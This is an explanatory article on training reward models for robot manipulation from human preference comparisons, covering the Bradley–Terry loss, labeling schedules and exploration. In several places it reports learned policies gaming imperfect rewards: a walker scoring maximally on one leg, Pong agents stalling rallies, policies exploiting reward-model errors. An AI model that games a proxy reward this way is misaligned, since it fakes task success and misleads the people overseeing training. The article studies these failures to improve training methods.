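# Collecting Human Preferences in Rounds to Train Reward Models for Robot Manipulation

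## How a reward is learned from comparisons of robot motions

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what people want when nobody can write it down as a formula. People watch pairs of short videos of the robot and choose the one they prefer in each pair. A computer uses these choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores behavior, and the robot then practices until its behavior scores well. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is best known for its use in training chatbots. It is particularly appealing for manipulation tasks, such as grasping, turning, pushing and passing objects, because people care how a robot hand moves as well as whether the object ends up in the right place.

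### One hand passes an object to another

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, trained simulated robot hands on 20 tasks. In one task, HandOver, a five-fingered hand must pass an object to a second hand. Each hand has 24 joints, 20 of them driven by motors. At every time step, a program called the policy reads 398 numbers that describe the joints, the fingertips and the object, and outputs 40 numbers, a target angle for each driven joint across both hands. A trajectory is the record of all the policy's inputs and outputs in one attempt, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

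Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. After each step, a reward function returns a number. The return is the sum of these numbers over a trajectory, usually with later ones weighted slightly less. The training algorithm shifts the policy toward actions that led to higher returns. It receives no other information about the task, so training does not constrain any aspect of the behavior that the reward function omits.

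For HandOver, the reward that programmers wrote by hand is short:

reward = exp(−0.2 × (α × distance + rotation)) + c × (sum of squared actions)

Distance and rotation measure how far the object is from its goal position and orientation, α sets their relative weight, and c sets the size of a penalty on large joint commands. The first term reaches its maximum of 1 when the object matches the goal exactly. The reward does not measure finger posture. A policy that moves the object with crossed fingers or a violent jerk can receive about as much reward as one that moves smoothly, and with 40 joint commands to choose, there are many unnatural ways to succeed. Ding and colleagues found many of these, such as fingers that twisted around each other after a throw, over-stretched hands, and unnatural grasps.

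Ding and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding penalties on joint torque and energy use to the formula. Average success across four tasks fell from 71% to 45%. On a task that involves twisting off a bottle cap, it fell from 63% to zero because the penalties made the joints stiff and the fingers stayed almost straight. On HandOver, it fell only from 83% to 78%, but some fingers still stretched out oddly. They tested only one choice of penalties and one set of weights, so others might have worked better. Still, the results show that such penalties are imprecise, since plenty of bad hand motion has low torque, just as good hand motion does.

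The problem can affect task success as well as style. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), the proposed method earned the highest return of the methods compared on a simulated door-opening task, but it opened the door relatively rarely. The paper attributes this to an imprecise hand-written reward.

A person can see at once that the twisted fingers are wrong, but showing the robot what to do instead is much harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for goals that people can recognize but not necessarily demonstrate. In its best-known example, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in that robot's body, and it is hard to write a reward formula that would produce one. A robot hand looks more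 like ours, but its joints and proportions differ, so a demonstrator has to wear tracking equipment and software has to translate each human pose into a robot pose. Ding and colleagues roughly estimate that a demonstration takes minutes of an expert's time, while a comparison takes anyone 10 to 20 seconds.

### From a choice to a probability

A comparison consists of two trajectories or segments, A and B, and one person's answer about which is better. The reward model has to assign scores r(A) and r(B) that account for the answer. People may answer differently when they see the same pair twice, so the model needs a rule that turns the two scores into a probability for each answer.

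Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the usual rule from a simple picture of the person. Each trajectory has some worth to that person, who perceives it with a random error. The person picks A when

r(A) + error(A) > r(B) + error(B),

or, rearranged, when error(B) − error(A) is smaller than r(A) − r(B). Now suppose that the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The difference of two such errors follows the logistic distribution, and the chance that it falls below a given number has a simple closed form. The result is

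P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, predicts the probability that a person prefers motion A to motion B using only the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability climbs toward 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, predicting who will win from the gap between two players' ratings.

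Training fits the scores by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. The loss is near zero when the model confidently predicts that answer and large when it confidently predicts a different one. Minimizing the total loss over all comparisons finds the scores that make the recorded answers most probable.

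Suppose the model scores one HandOver attempt, A, at 2.0 and another, B, at 1.2. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 0.69. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln(0.69) = 0.37. If the person chooses B, which had a predicted chance of 0.31, the loss is −ln(0.31) = 1.17.

A gradient step then changes the scores to lower the loss, by an amount proportional to the probability the model had given to the answer the person didn't choose. When the person agrees with the model, that probability is 0.31. If the step size is 1 and the scores can move freely, A rises to 2.31 and B falls to 0.89, and the model now predicts A with probability 0.81. When the person disagrees, the correction is 0.69, so A falls to 1.31, B rises to 1.89, and the ranking flips. A real reward model is a neural network, so the step changes the network's weights, and by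 much less. Because the same weights score every trajectory, the scores of attempts that resemble A move with A's score. A thousand comparisons can therefore produce scores for attempts that nobody has watched, but a mistaken answer also affects the scores of similar attempts.

When a person calls two segments equally good, Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly between them, so the loss is lowest when their scores are equal. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the example, this lowers the prediction from 0.69 to 0.67, and no prediction can exceed 0.95, however large the gap between scores. Without this assumption, a single careless click on an obvious pair produces a very large loss and changes the scores a lot.

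Newer systems still use this rule. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) train on the same loss for a real robot arm that folds shorts and sets a table, with a separate score for each quality people name, such as speed or carefulness.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 5 to the score of every trajectory doesn't change the differences between scores, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. Comparisons therefore can't determine the zero point of the scores, no matter how many are collected. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues normalized the learned rewards to have zero mean and a constant spread before training a policy on them.

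Adding a constant to the reward is usually harmless because it doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it can matter when attempts differ in length. Reward models often score single steps and add up the scores, so a constant added to each step cancels out when people compare clips of equal length. When an attempt can end early, a positive constant rewards the policy for prolonging it and a negative one rewards the policy for finishing quickly, whatever people prefer. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments for a different reason. They wanted human answers to be the only source of guidance, and an episode that stops when the robot falls over reveals that falling is bad.

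*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly what else comparisons of whole trajectories leave undetermined about the reward. The reward for each move from state s to state s′ can change by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount on later rewards and Φ gives each state any number, as long as all starting states get the same one. In HandOver this could be a bonus for bringing the object nearer to the second hand, which the robot loses if the object moves away again. Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel, except for a constant from the starting state. Two reward models that differ in this way therefore predict identical answers about whole trajectories and have the same best policies, but they can differ on whether a particular moment was good. Comparisons of segments that start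 and stop anywhere reduce this ambiguity. The paper shows that if people could compare segments of every length, including a single step against nothing, their answers would determine the reward for every move that is physically possible. Real labelers mostly see clips of similar length, so their answers fall well short of determining it.

The scale of the scores is a subtler matter. The general form of the rule multiplies the gap by a coefficient β, which stands for how consistent the person is:

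P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B)))).

If β, which measures how reliably a labeler picks the higher-scoring motion, is 1, a score gap of 0.8 gives a 0.69 probability of picking that motion. A gap of 0.4 gives the same probability if β is 2. The comparisons alone therefore can't show whether a person sees large differences unreliably or small differences reliably. Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires calibration on a task where the true reward is known. Most work sets β to 1, which puts the scores in units of the labelers' noise.

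Some inconsistency in people's choices is useful because it shows how far apart the rewards are. If people prefer A to B 69% of the time and A to C 95% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model A's reward is 0.8 higher than B's and 2.9 higher than C's. If they always chose A, their answers would show that A is best but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, noisy choices that follow this model reveal more about the reward than perfect choices do. The proof assumes unlimited data and errors that fit the model exactly, and neither assumption holds for a few thousand comparisons from five people. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) are more cautious and say that comparisons determine a reward only up to transformations that preserve the order. They trained a reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, using a comparison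 loss and a second loss on expert videos, where the target rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the task proceeds. The second loss sets the size of the rewards. The comparisons, which their software assembled without new human labels, mainly teach the model to rank failed attempts, whose progress has no clear numerical value.

The network's design can also set the scale of the scores, sometimes without anyone mentioning it. The reward model of Ding and colleagues scores short windows of motion and ends in a tanh function, which keeps every score between −1 and 1. It therefore could not produce the score of 2.0 in the example above. Two scores can differ by at most 2, so the model can never assign a probability above about 88% to a preference between two windows.

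Comparisons also reflect only what labelers can see in a video. Christiano and colleagues dropped the torque penalty from their simulated tasks because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. Ding and colleagues expect human-like motion to use less energy and be easier on the joints. This is plausible, but their labelers judged how the motion looked.

### Imitation, and training on preferences directly

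Imitation learning starts from demonstrations instead. A person performs the task, usually by steering the robot, and the policy learns to output the recorded action in each recorded situation. This requires no score or trial and error, and good demonstrations can teach preferences too. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 312 simulated tasks with instructions such as keeping away from part of a table or placing a mug with its handle outward. Current robot policies did poorly when simply told the preference. Further training on demonstrations made preferences learnable, but carrying a preference over to new tasks, or handling two that conflict, remained difficult. Kaufmann and colleagues add that an imitator struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behavior they would want from a machine, as when a driver who brakes late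 may well want a car that brakes early.

Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from demonstrations. A demonstration shows what the expert chose but not how much worse the alternatives were. According to an analysis by Skalse and colleagues, demonstrations by a perfect expert leave the reward more ambiguous than almost any other kind of data.

A third approach trains the policy directly from comparisons, without a reward model. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) dispute the usual assumption that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards. If reward arrives only when the second hand holds the object, two clips that end before then both sum to zero, yet people would prefer the one in which the object is moving toward that hand. People seem to judge how far each action falls short of the best available one. Under a standard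 form of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness, this shortfall is proportional to the logarithm of the probability that the best policy gives to the action. Hejna and colleagues therefore replace r(A) and r(B) in the Bradley–Terry formula with the policy's log-probabilities, so the same cross-entropy loss trains the policy to make the actions in preferred segments more likely.

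The free constant also disappears, because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1 and so cannot all rise together. With limited data, many policies still fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favor actions the data never contained. On simulated manipulation from camera images, the method matched earlier reinforcement learning methods while running 1.6 times as fast, and with denser comparisons it beat them on five of six tasks.

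Later work applied direct training to real robots. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) applies the approach of Hejna and colleagues to preferences from a large image-and-text model, in simulation and on physical manipulation tasks. Moletta, Welle and Kragic (2026), in *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation*, compared four direct methods with plain imitation for folding real clothes in a person's preferred way. The direct methods did better and needed fewer demonstrations. But each policy learned from 60 demonstrations of the wanted fold and 60 of an unwanted one, so someone still had to be able to perform the task. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that an earlier direct method needs pairs of attempts made under the same conditions,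 which are infeasible to collect outside a simulator.

Training a separate reward model adds a stage, and the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors. But the model can score attempts that no person has seen, which let Christiano and colleagues train policies with human feedback on less than 1% of the policies' experience. Researchers can also measure the model's errors by comparing its rankings with people's answers on pairs held out from training.

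Training proceeds in rounds of four steps. The current policies attempt the tasks, and people compare pairs of the resulting trajectories. The reward model then trains again with the new answers included, and the policies train again on the updated scores. In the next round, people compare videos of the retrained policies.

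## What one round contains and why rounds are repeated

The four steps of a round happen one after another. The policies stay fixed while people judge them. The reward model then trains on every comparison made so far and stays fixed while the policies train on it.

Because of this order, the reward model is trained on behavior recorded before the policies' latest training, so by the end of a round it is scoring behavior that nobody has watched yet. Schedules differ mainly in how much the policies can change before people watch them again.

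### Four rounds with simulated hands

Ding and colleagues ran four large, clearly separated rounds in 2023. They count each round as starting with policy training, so the numbering differs but the cycle is the same. In the first round, they trained 10 policies for each of 20 tasks. Each policy started from a different random seed and trained for 20,000 episodes, or practice attempts. No reward model existed yet, so the policies learned from the hand-written task reward, plus a term that pushed them to behave differently from one another.

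The researchers checked copies of each policy saved 1,000 episodes apart, kept the copies that could complete the task, and recorded five attempts with each. This gave about 12,300 trajectories from roughly 12 usable copies per policy. After watching the videos, they dropped three tasks that the policies could hardly complete, which left 17.

Later rounds were smaller. Each policy resumed training from its previous state for 5,000 episodes, with the reward model's score now added to the task reward. The policies then produced about 4,100 trajectories per round.

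Five labelers made 1,000 comparisons in each round. At 10 to 20 seconds per comparison, their combined work took three to six hours per round and 11 to 22 hours over the whole project. A thousand pairs contain at most 2,000 different trajectories, so the labelers saw no more than a sixth of the first round's trajectories and no more than half of each later round's. With 17 tasks, each received about 60 comparisons per round.

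Software cut every compared trajectory into overlapping windows of eight time steps, each about a third of a second long, and turned 1,000 answers into between 100,000 and 200,000 labeled examples. All the windows from one trajectory share a single answer, including windows in which the hand did nothing remarkable, so the larger training set contains no more human judgment than the original 1,000 answers.

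### Labels that arrive during training

The 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once instead of in separate rounds. The policy trained and produced clips, people compared the clips, and the reward model trained on their answers. Each process used the latest output of the others, so the reward kept changing while the policy trained on it.

The rate of labeling fell over time. On the simulated robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came at the very start, from a policy that had learned nothing and moved at random. With a budget of 700 comparisons, that is 175. After T time steps of practice, the rate was proportional to

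2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000).

After 2 million steps, labelers were therefore supposed to answer at half the initial rate, and after 6 million steps at a quarter of it. On this schedule, the first 2 million steps receive as many labels as the next 4 million, and as many as the 8 million after those. Christiano and colleagues chose this as a compromise, because the policy needs a decent reward model from the beginning, but the reward model also needs fresh labels as the policy reaches new situations.

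The contractors who labeled the videos worked at uneven rates and followed the schedule only roughly. Christiano and colleagues blame the irregular progress of their one-legged robot on one contractor who departed from the usual schedule. They also suspect that bursts of labeling in their video-game experiments concentrated the answers on a narrow range of behavior. Continuous labeling needs people on call throughout training, whereas with separate rounds a finished set of videos can wait until the labelers are free.

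*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) uses an approach in between. Training pauses at a fixed interval for a short labeling session. The software then retrains the reward model, rescores all the robot's stored experience, and resumes training the policy. For simulated walking and running, the interval was 20,000 time steps, or roughly 20 episodes. With a budget of 1,400 comparisons, two of the robots had 10 sessions of 140 and a four-legged one had 20 sessions of 70.

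Before the first session, the policy explored for 10,000 steps with a reward for reaching states unlike those it had already visited. Lee and colleagues added this stage because a new policy moves at random, and people learn little from comparing two clips of random movement. Christiano and colleagues had used a quarter of their labels on such clips.

Lee and colleagues also tested six manipulation tasks with a simulated arm. For four of them, including opening a door and pressing a button, they held a session of 64 comparisons every 2,400 steps, with total budgets from 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons. For the other two, opening a drawer and sweeping an object, they held a session of 128 comparisons every 4,800 steps, with total budgets of 25,000 and 50,000. The largest budget works out to about 390 sessions.

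In the manipulation experiments, every question was answered by a synthetic labeler, a program that looks up the true reward and picks the clip with more of it. The contractors in the 2017 study took three to five seconds per answer, so 50,000 answers would take one person 42 to 69 hours. When Lee and colleagues did the labeling themselves, they made 50 to 200 comparisons per behavior and spent an hour at most. Their one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, compared with 900 in the 2017 study. But none of the behaviors they taught by hand involved manipulating an object, so the manipulation results are weak evidence of how many sessions a person would need.

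### Rounds on a real arm

A physical robot makes one attempt at a time, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, so running twenty thousand episodes per policy is not feasible. Torne and colleagues, who published their freeform method in June 2026, therefore start with recorded trajectories. For most of their tasks, these are human demonstrations of varying quality.

People compare pairs from this store, and the reward model trains on all the comparisons made so far. It then scores every stored trajectory on each quality that people have named. The policy learns to reproduce the stored actions, with each trajectory's scores as part of its input. When the researchers run the policy, they enter high scores, and it produces the kind of movement that went with high scores in the data. The new attempts go into the store, and the cycle repeats. The last round ends once the policy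 is trained.

Torne and colleagues used the following amounts of data on a Franka arm, a common research robot. The figures are totals for each task.

| Task | Demonstrations | Attempts by the robot's own policies | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting toast on a plate | 148 | 128 | 295 |
| Setting a table | 100 | 270 | 325 |
| Folding shorts | 138 | 130 | 239 |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 0 | 400 | 250 |

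The number of pairs per task is close to that of Ding and colleagues, whose 4,000 comparisons average about 235 for each of 17 tasks. Each pair yields more information here because people judge it on several qualities, so the 295 pairs for the toast task produced over 1,477 separate judgments. The main difference is that the robot makes only a few hundred attempts, down from tens of thousands of episodes per policy. Demonstrations make up for some of this loss, as does the starting policy, which other researchers had already trained on large amounts of robot data.

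Success rates rose with each round on the table and shorts tasks. Across all four tasks, the final policies averaged 75% success, compared with 31% for policies that only imitated the original data. Each round added newer attempts and labels but also increased their total number, so these gains don't show how much repeating the rounds helped by itself.

### The argument for going round again

Successful training makes a policy behave in ways that earlier policies rarely or never did, so the old comparisons contain few examples of the new behavior. Every successful round therefore causes some distribution shift, which is a change in the behavior that the reward model scores.

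The reward model's scores for the new behavior are less reliable. When an attempt resembles nothing people have watched, its score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Unreliable scores are harmful because the policy moves toward whatever scores highest, so the errors don't average out. Suppose a HandOver policy could learn either of two new ways to catch the object. People would value one at 1.1 and the other at 0.7, but the reward model scores the better catch at 0.9 and the worse one at 1.2. Its average error is small, yet training favors the worse catch. With hundreds of possible catches instead of two, the one with the highest score is even more likely to be overrated. Hand-written rewards have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues found that a simulated two-legged walker could earn the maximum score while walking on one leg.

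New labels help because they cover behavior that the reward model scores wrongly. Once the policy has adopted the bad catch, the next set of videos contains many examples of it. People reject them, and the reward model's score for the bad catch drops. Another thousand comparisons of the old videos would do much less, since the bad catch hardly appears there. Training the policy exposes the reward model's most damaging mistakes, provided that people label the new videos.

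That last step works only if people can see the problem. If a catch puts a dangerous load on a joint but looks fine on video, more rounds will not remove it. The case for repeating rounds is also weaker when the policy changes little between them, or when the first batch of comparisons covers most of what later policies will do. Liang and colleagues tried to get such broad coverage by using a million trajectories for their reward model.

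Another way to weaken it is to give the reward model inputs that look similar in old and new situations. Ding and colleagues gave theirs only the joint positions and motor commands of a single hand, with no information about the object or the task. Crossed fingers produce nearly the same numbers whether the hand is throwing a ball or opening a door, so a model that has learned to score them low in one task may well do so in another.

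Torne and colleagues give a separate reason to repeat rounds. On the shorts task, people in the early rounds mostly judged whether each fold happened. Once the robot folded reliably, they judged wrinkles and the final alignment of the cloth. Even a reward model that predicted the early answers perfectly would have had little data about wrinkles, because people could not compare them until the robot completed the folds.

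### What happens when all the labels come first

Christiano and colleagues tested the argument by training policies on simulated robot tasks with 700 synthetic labels, averaging the results of five runs. They compared the normal version, in which labels arrived throughout training, with a version called "no online queries", in which all the labels came at the beginning.

The policies trained with only early labels performed poorly on the true reward, which training never used directly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and that maximizing this part could lead to bizarre behavior. In the video game Pong, for example, some of these policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they kept the same rally going endlessly. This is probably because an untrained player loses most points, so the early clips contain many examples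 of losing and few of scoring.

The two versions differed in the behavior that the labels described. Both used 700 labels on the robot tasks, and the synthetic labeler made no mistakes, so neither a shortage of labels nor careless answers can explain the difference in results.

But the experiment compares two extremes, labeling once at the start and labeling throughout training. Early clips show a policy that moves at random, so the reward model in the weaker version was trained on almost no competent behavior. The experiment did not test how well one batch of labels would work if the clips came from policies that could already do the task, or how many rounds are enough.

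Most of the robot tasks in this experiment were locomotion, such as making a two-legged or four-legged body move to the right. The task closest to manipulation was holding the tip of an arm near a target dot, without touching anything. The effect should have the same direction in manipulation, because a manipulation policy also changes during training and its reward model also has to extrapolate. The size of the effect may differ, and there are reasons to expect either a larger or a smaller one.

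Early labels could be even less useful in manipulation. People can rank clips of a thrashing walker because it still moves a little to the right or left, but an arm that moves at random may never touch the door handle, and comparing two such clips reveals nothing about how to turn it. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues allowed at most 1,400 comparisons for locomotion and between 2,500 and 50,000 for manipulation. The difference could also have other causes, since the manipulation clips lasted 10 time steps instead of 50 and the starting and goal positions varied between attempts.

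Recent manipulation systems, however, rarely start from random movement. Ding and colleagues showed their labelers policies that could already complete the tasks. They also kept the task reward throughout training, which limits how far a policy can drift while maximizing the reward model's score. Torne and colleagues began most tasks with demonstrations. In both cases the first reward model learns from competent behavior, so a single round should fail less badly than it did in 2017.

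A fair test of repeated rounds would train two sets of manipulation policies with 4,000 comparisons each. One set would get all its comparisons from first-round videos, and the other would get 1,000 from each of four rounds. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Torne and colleagues ran this test. Their later policies had more training and more labels, as well as more recent ones, so the case for repeated rounds in manipulation still rests largely on reasoning and on evidence from simpler tasks.

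### Where the loop came from

The cycle is older than its use with neural networks. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag published a first version of preference-based policy learning in 2011, and Christiano and colleagues write that their own algorithm follows the same basic approach as the trio's 2012 paper. In the 2012 work, people compared whole trajectories on small problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom. The reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features.

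A reward of this kind extrapolates more safely than a neural network. If the features are well chosen, a few comparisons are enough to determine the weights, which also apply to behavior that nobody has seen. Repeating rounds is useful here mainly because each answer helps to choose the next question. Neural networks removed the need for hand-coded features but made unfamiliar behavior a much bigger problem.

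Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli introduced comparisons of short segments in 2012, and Christiano and colleagues closely follow their way of asking questions. Wilson and colleagues assumed that people have an ideal policy in mind and prefer whichever segment comes closer to it. They estimated that policy by Bayesian inference, without reinforcement learning, and tested the method only on synthetic answers. They also assumed that the robot could start a segment from any chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible on a real robot.

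Daniel and colleagues applied the loop to physical manipulation in *Active Reward Learning* (2014), in which people gave numerical ratings to a robot's individual grasps instead of choosing between two. The 2017 system borrowed from this work the idea of asking people questions where the reward model is least certain.

Using short clips reduced the human time needed for each comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, with less than ten times as much human time. Learning a separate reward model also mattered, because it let the robot practice without a trainer's live feedback. In some other systems of the period, the robot learned only during episodes when a trainer was giving feedback, which is unworkable for a policy that needs thousands of hours of practice.

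### Loops built on success labels

Many current robot systems repeat a similar cycle without collecting comparisons. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, developed at the company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. The robot attempts a task, and a person labels the attempt as a success or a failure. An expert can also take control during the attempt to correct a mistake.

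A second network, the value function, then trains on all the data collected so far to predict how long the robot will take to finish from any moment. Software uses these predictions to mark each action as better or worse than expected. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, with the mark as part of its input, and the researchers set the mark to "better" when they run it. They repeat these steps one or more times. In the conference version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) restart both networks from their pretrained state in every round, while Ding and colleagues continue from the previous round. The method more than doubled the rate of completed work on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures.

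The argument for repeating rounds also applies here, but less strongly. Like a reward model, the value function has to be updated as the policy changes. But a person labels every new attempt directly, so judging whether the task succeeded doesn't depend on a learned model. If the policy exploits errors in the value function, a person will still label its failed attempts as failures in the next round.

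A success label records so little that it treats a careful success and a clumsy one alike, except that the value function favors the faster one. Torne and colleagues compared the approaches in simulation, on a task that required placing two objects in the right order without dropping either. Their own version of the success-label method succeeded 17% of the time. With the same number of pairs, comparisons of overall quality reached 73% and the freeform method reached 84%, so most of the gain came from using comparisons at all, and less from splitting them into separate qualities. The starting data for this task contained few complete successes, which puts success labels at a particular disadvantage. The policies were also small networks trained from scratch, so the result does not measure the performance of *π*0.6* itself.

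### Loops built on interventions

Other systems learn from when a person takes over. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) let an operator override a real Franka arm with a 3D mouse during training. Each override produces a comparison, so the operator doesn't have to answer a question. For the state in which the override happened, software stores the operator's action as preferred and the action the policy had just proposed as rejected.

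These pairs train the policy directly, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on a success signal. A learned weight controls how strongly the operator's choice counts in each state. It is high where the operator's action still looks better than the policy's own, and it falls as the policy's actions improve. Without help, the final policies pressed a bell in every trial, pushed a ball successfully in 70% of trials and moved a sandbag in 68%. The comparisons were not enough by themselves, since success on the bell task fell to 34% without reinforcement learning on the success signal.

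*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of pair to correct how training assigns credit. When an operator rescues an attempt and it succeeds, ordinary training gives some of the credit to the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. The paper's method, PACT, learns what steady progress looks like from 20 demonstrations per task, then finds the stretch before the rescue where progress went backward. If the current estimates rank the policy's action above the operator's, PACT lowers the estimated value of the actions in that stretch. Across five tasks on a real arm, PACT averaged 82.5% success, compared with 58% for an earlier intervention method. It also reduced the share of steps under human control from 47% to 32% and average training time from 81 minutes to 63.

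Interventions nearly eliminate the lag that makes separate rounds risky, because every correction concerns something the current policy is about to do. But each comparison is narrower, covering one action at one moment, and nobody sees where the rejected action would have led. The operator also has to watch throughout training and be able to steer the robot.

The steering does not have to be perfect. Mo and colleagues tried the sandbag task with operators who only moved the arm away from danger and not toward the goal. Success fell from 68% to 52%, compared with a fall from 66% to 30% for a rival method that imitates the operator more closely. But a 3D mouse supplies only six numbers, for the position and angle of a single gripper, while the two simulated hands of Ding and colleagues need at least 40 at every time step.

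## Choosing the policies and pairs that people see

Training and exploration determine which behaviors the robot produces, and a selection rule determines which pairs of them a labeler compares. A poor selection rule wastes labels, but a poor set of behaviors is worse because no rule can select a good motion that the robot never made.

Ding and colleagues trained policies to behave differently from one another, then paired trajectories from the same task at random. Christiano and colleagues instead took whatever clips their policy produced and used the reward model to choose which pairs to show people.

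### Training policies to differ from one another

Ten training runs with different random seeds don't necessarily produce ten different behaviors. Ding and colleagues warn that such policies tend to settle on one or a few ways of doing the task, so they added a diversity loss to the training. It compares each action a of the new policy, taken in state s, with what every earlier policy πᵢ would do there:

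diversity loss = average over earlier policies of −1 / (1 + log πᵢ(a|s))

The term πᵢ(a|s) is the probability density that an earlier policy gives to the action. A small decrease in the log density lowers the loss, except at a log density of exactly −1, where the formula is undefined. Training therefore pushes the new policy toward actions that the earlier ones would rarely take. This effect weakens as the policies move apart, so training can focus on the task once the new policy behaves differently. At a log density of −3, a small decrease lowers the loss by a quarter of that decrease, and at −11 by only a hundredth.

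A common alternative is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for choosing actions more randomly. This makes each policy less predictable but does not reward policies for differing from each other.

Ding and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. They used each method to train 10 policies for 20,000 episodes, recorded 10 trajectories from each policy, and measured the Euclidean distance between the trajectories of different policies.

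| Task | Success with no bonus | Success with entropy bonus | Success with diversity loss | Distance with no bonus | Distance with entropy bonus | Distance with diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandOver | 85.4% | 77.3% | 85.2% | 53.0 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| Pen | 74.8% | 70.4% | 89.3% | 77.9 | 75.9 | 78.4 |
| CatchOver2Underarm | 76.2% | 65.4% | 81.3% | 53.8 | 54.7 | 57.3 |

The diversity loss increased the distance by 11% on HandOver and 7% on the catching task, but by less than 1% on Pen. It didn't clearly reduce success, whereas average success was lower with the entropy bonus on all three tasks. The success rates have standard deviations of 23 to 39 points, so the apparent gain on Pen could easily be chance. The three tasks were also among the easier ones. Euclidean distance counts any difference in the recorded numbers, including differences that a person would not notice or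 care about, so a larger distance doesn't necessarily make comparisons more useful.

### Exploring before anyone gives labels

The exploration that Lee and colleagues ran before their first labeling session used this reward for reaching a state s:

exploration reward = log(distance from s to its k-th nearest neighbor)

The neighbors are states that the robot has already visited, and k is a fixed number. The formula comes from an estimate of entropy, which measures how widely the robot's visits spread over possible states. Entropy is the average of −log p(s), where p(s) is the density of visits around s. That density is hard to compute for a robot with many joints, but we can estimate it from the neighbors. If the k-th nearest visited state is at distance d, a ball of radius d around s contains about k visits. In a space with q dimensions, the ball's volume grows as d^q, so the estimated density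 is proportional to 1/d^q, and −log p(s) is q × log d plus a constant. A robot that seeks states far from their neighbors therefore spreads its visits out.

This exploration sped up learning and raised final performance on a simulated four-legged walker, using 1,400 comparisons. Lee and colleagues also added it to their version of the 2017 method, where it helped on the four-legged and two-legged walkers.

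The reward doesn't distinguish between unfamiliar states, so an arm can earn it by moving around in an empty corner. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, use the labels collected so far to direct the exploration. Their bonus for a gripper position is its density in the preference data divided by its density in the robot's experience. The bonus is therefore largest for positions that are common in the comparisons but that the robot has rarely visited. They add it to the reward model's score, with a weight that shrinks during training. On a door-locking task, the robot was concentrating on the area around the lock by 200,000 steps. An earlier method that rewards visits to states where the reward model is uncertain showed no such focus.

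*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy some direction before any labels exist. It uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text, both as the labeler and to write a rough reward program from a description of the task. The program uses only quantities that a real robot could measure, such as the distance between two objects. The policy trains on this program until its return stops improving, then switches to the reward model. From then on, stretches of random action interrupt the policy to keep its behavior varied, and they become less frequent over time.

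In a test with a synthetic labeler, the final success rate was 25% with neither technique, 67% with the rough reward alone, 74% with the random stretches alone and 88% with both. All four versions used the same labeler, so these differences come from the behaviors available for comparison.

### Behavior that no policy produces

Some behaviors never appear, however varied the policies are. Ding and colleagues tried a task called SwingCup, which they later dropped. They gave the hands suitable starting poses and a carefully designed reward, but none of the resulting policies moved in a human-like way. They found that further rounds were unlikely to fix this.

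A comparison can only rank the behaviors it shows. Suppose every policy grips the cup with twisted fingers. People can choose the less twisted grip in each pair, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. If small changes lead step by step from there to a natural grip, each round may get a little closer. But if the natural grip requires approaching the cup from the other side, the comparisons contain no example of it, so the reward model's score for it is unreliable. Even a high score would have no effect unless the policy happened to try that approach. The solution has to come from outside the comparisons, such as from a demonstration or a different starting position.

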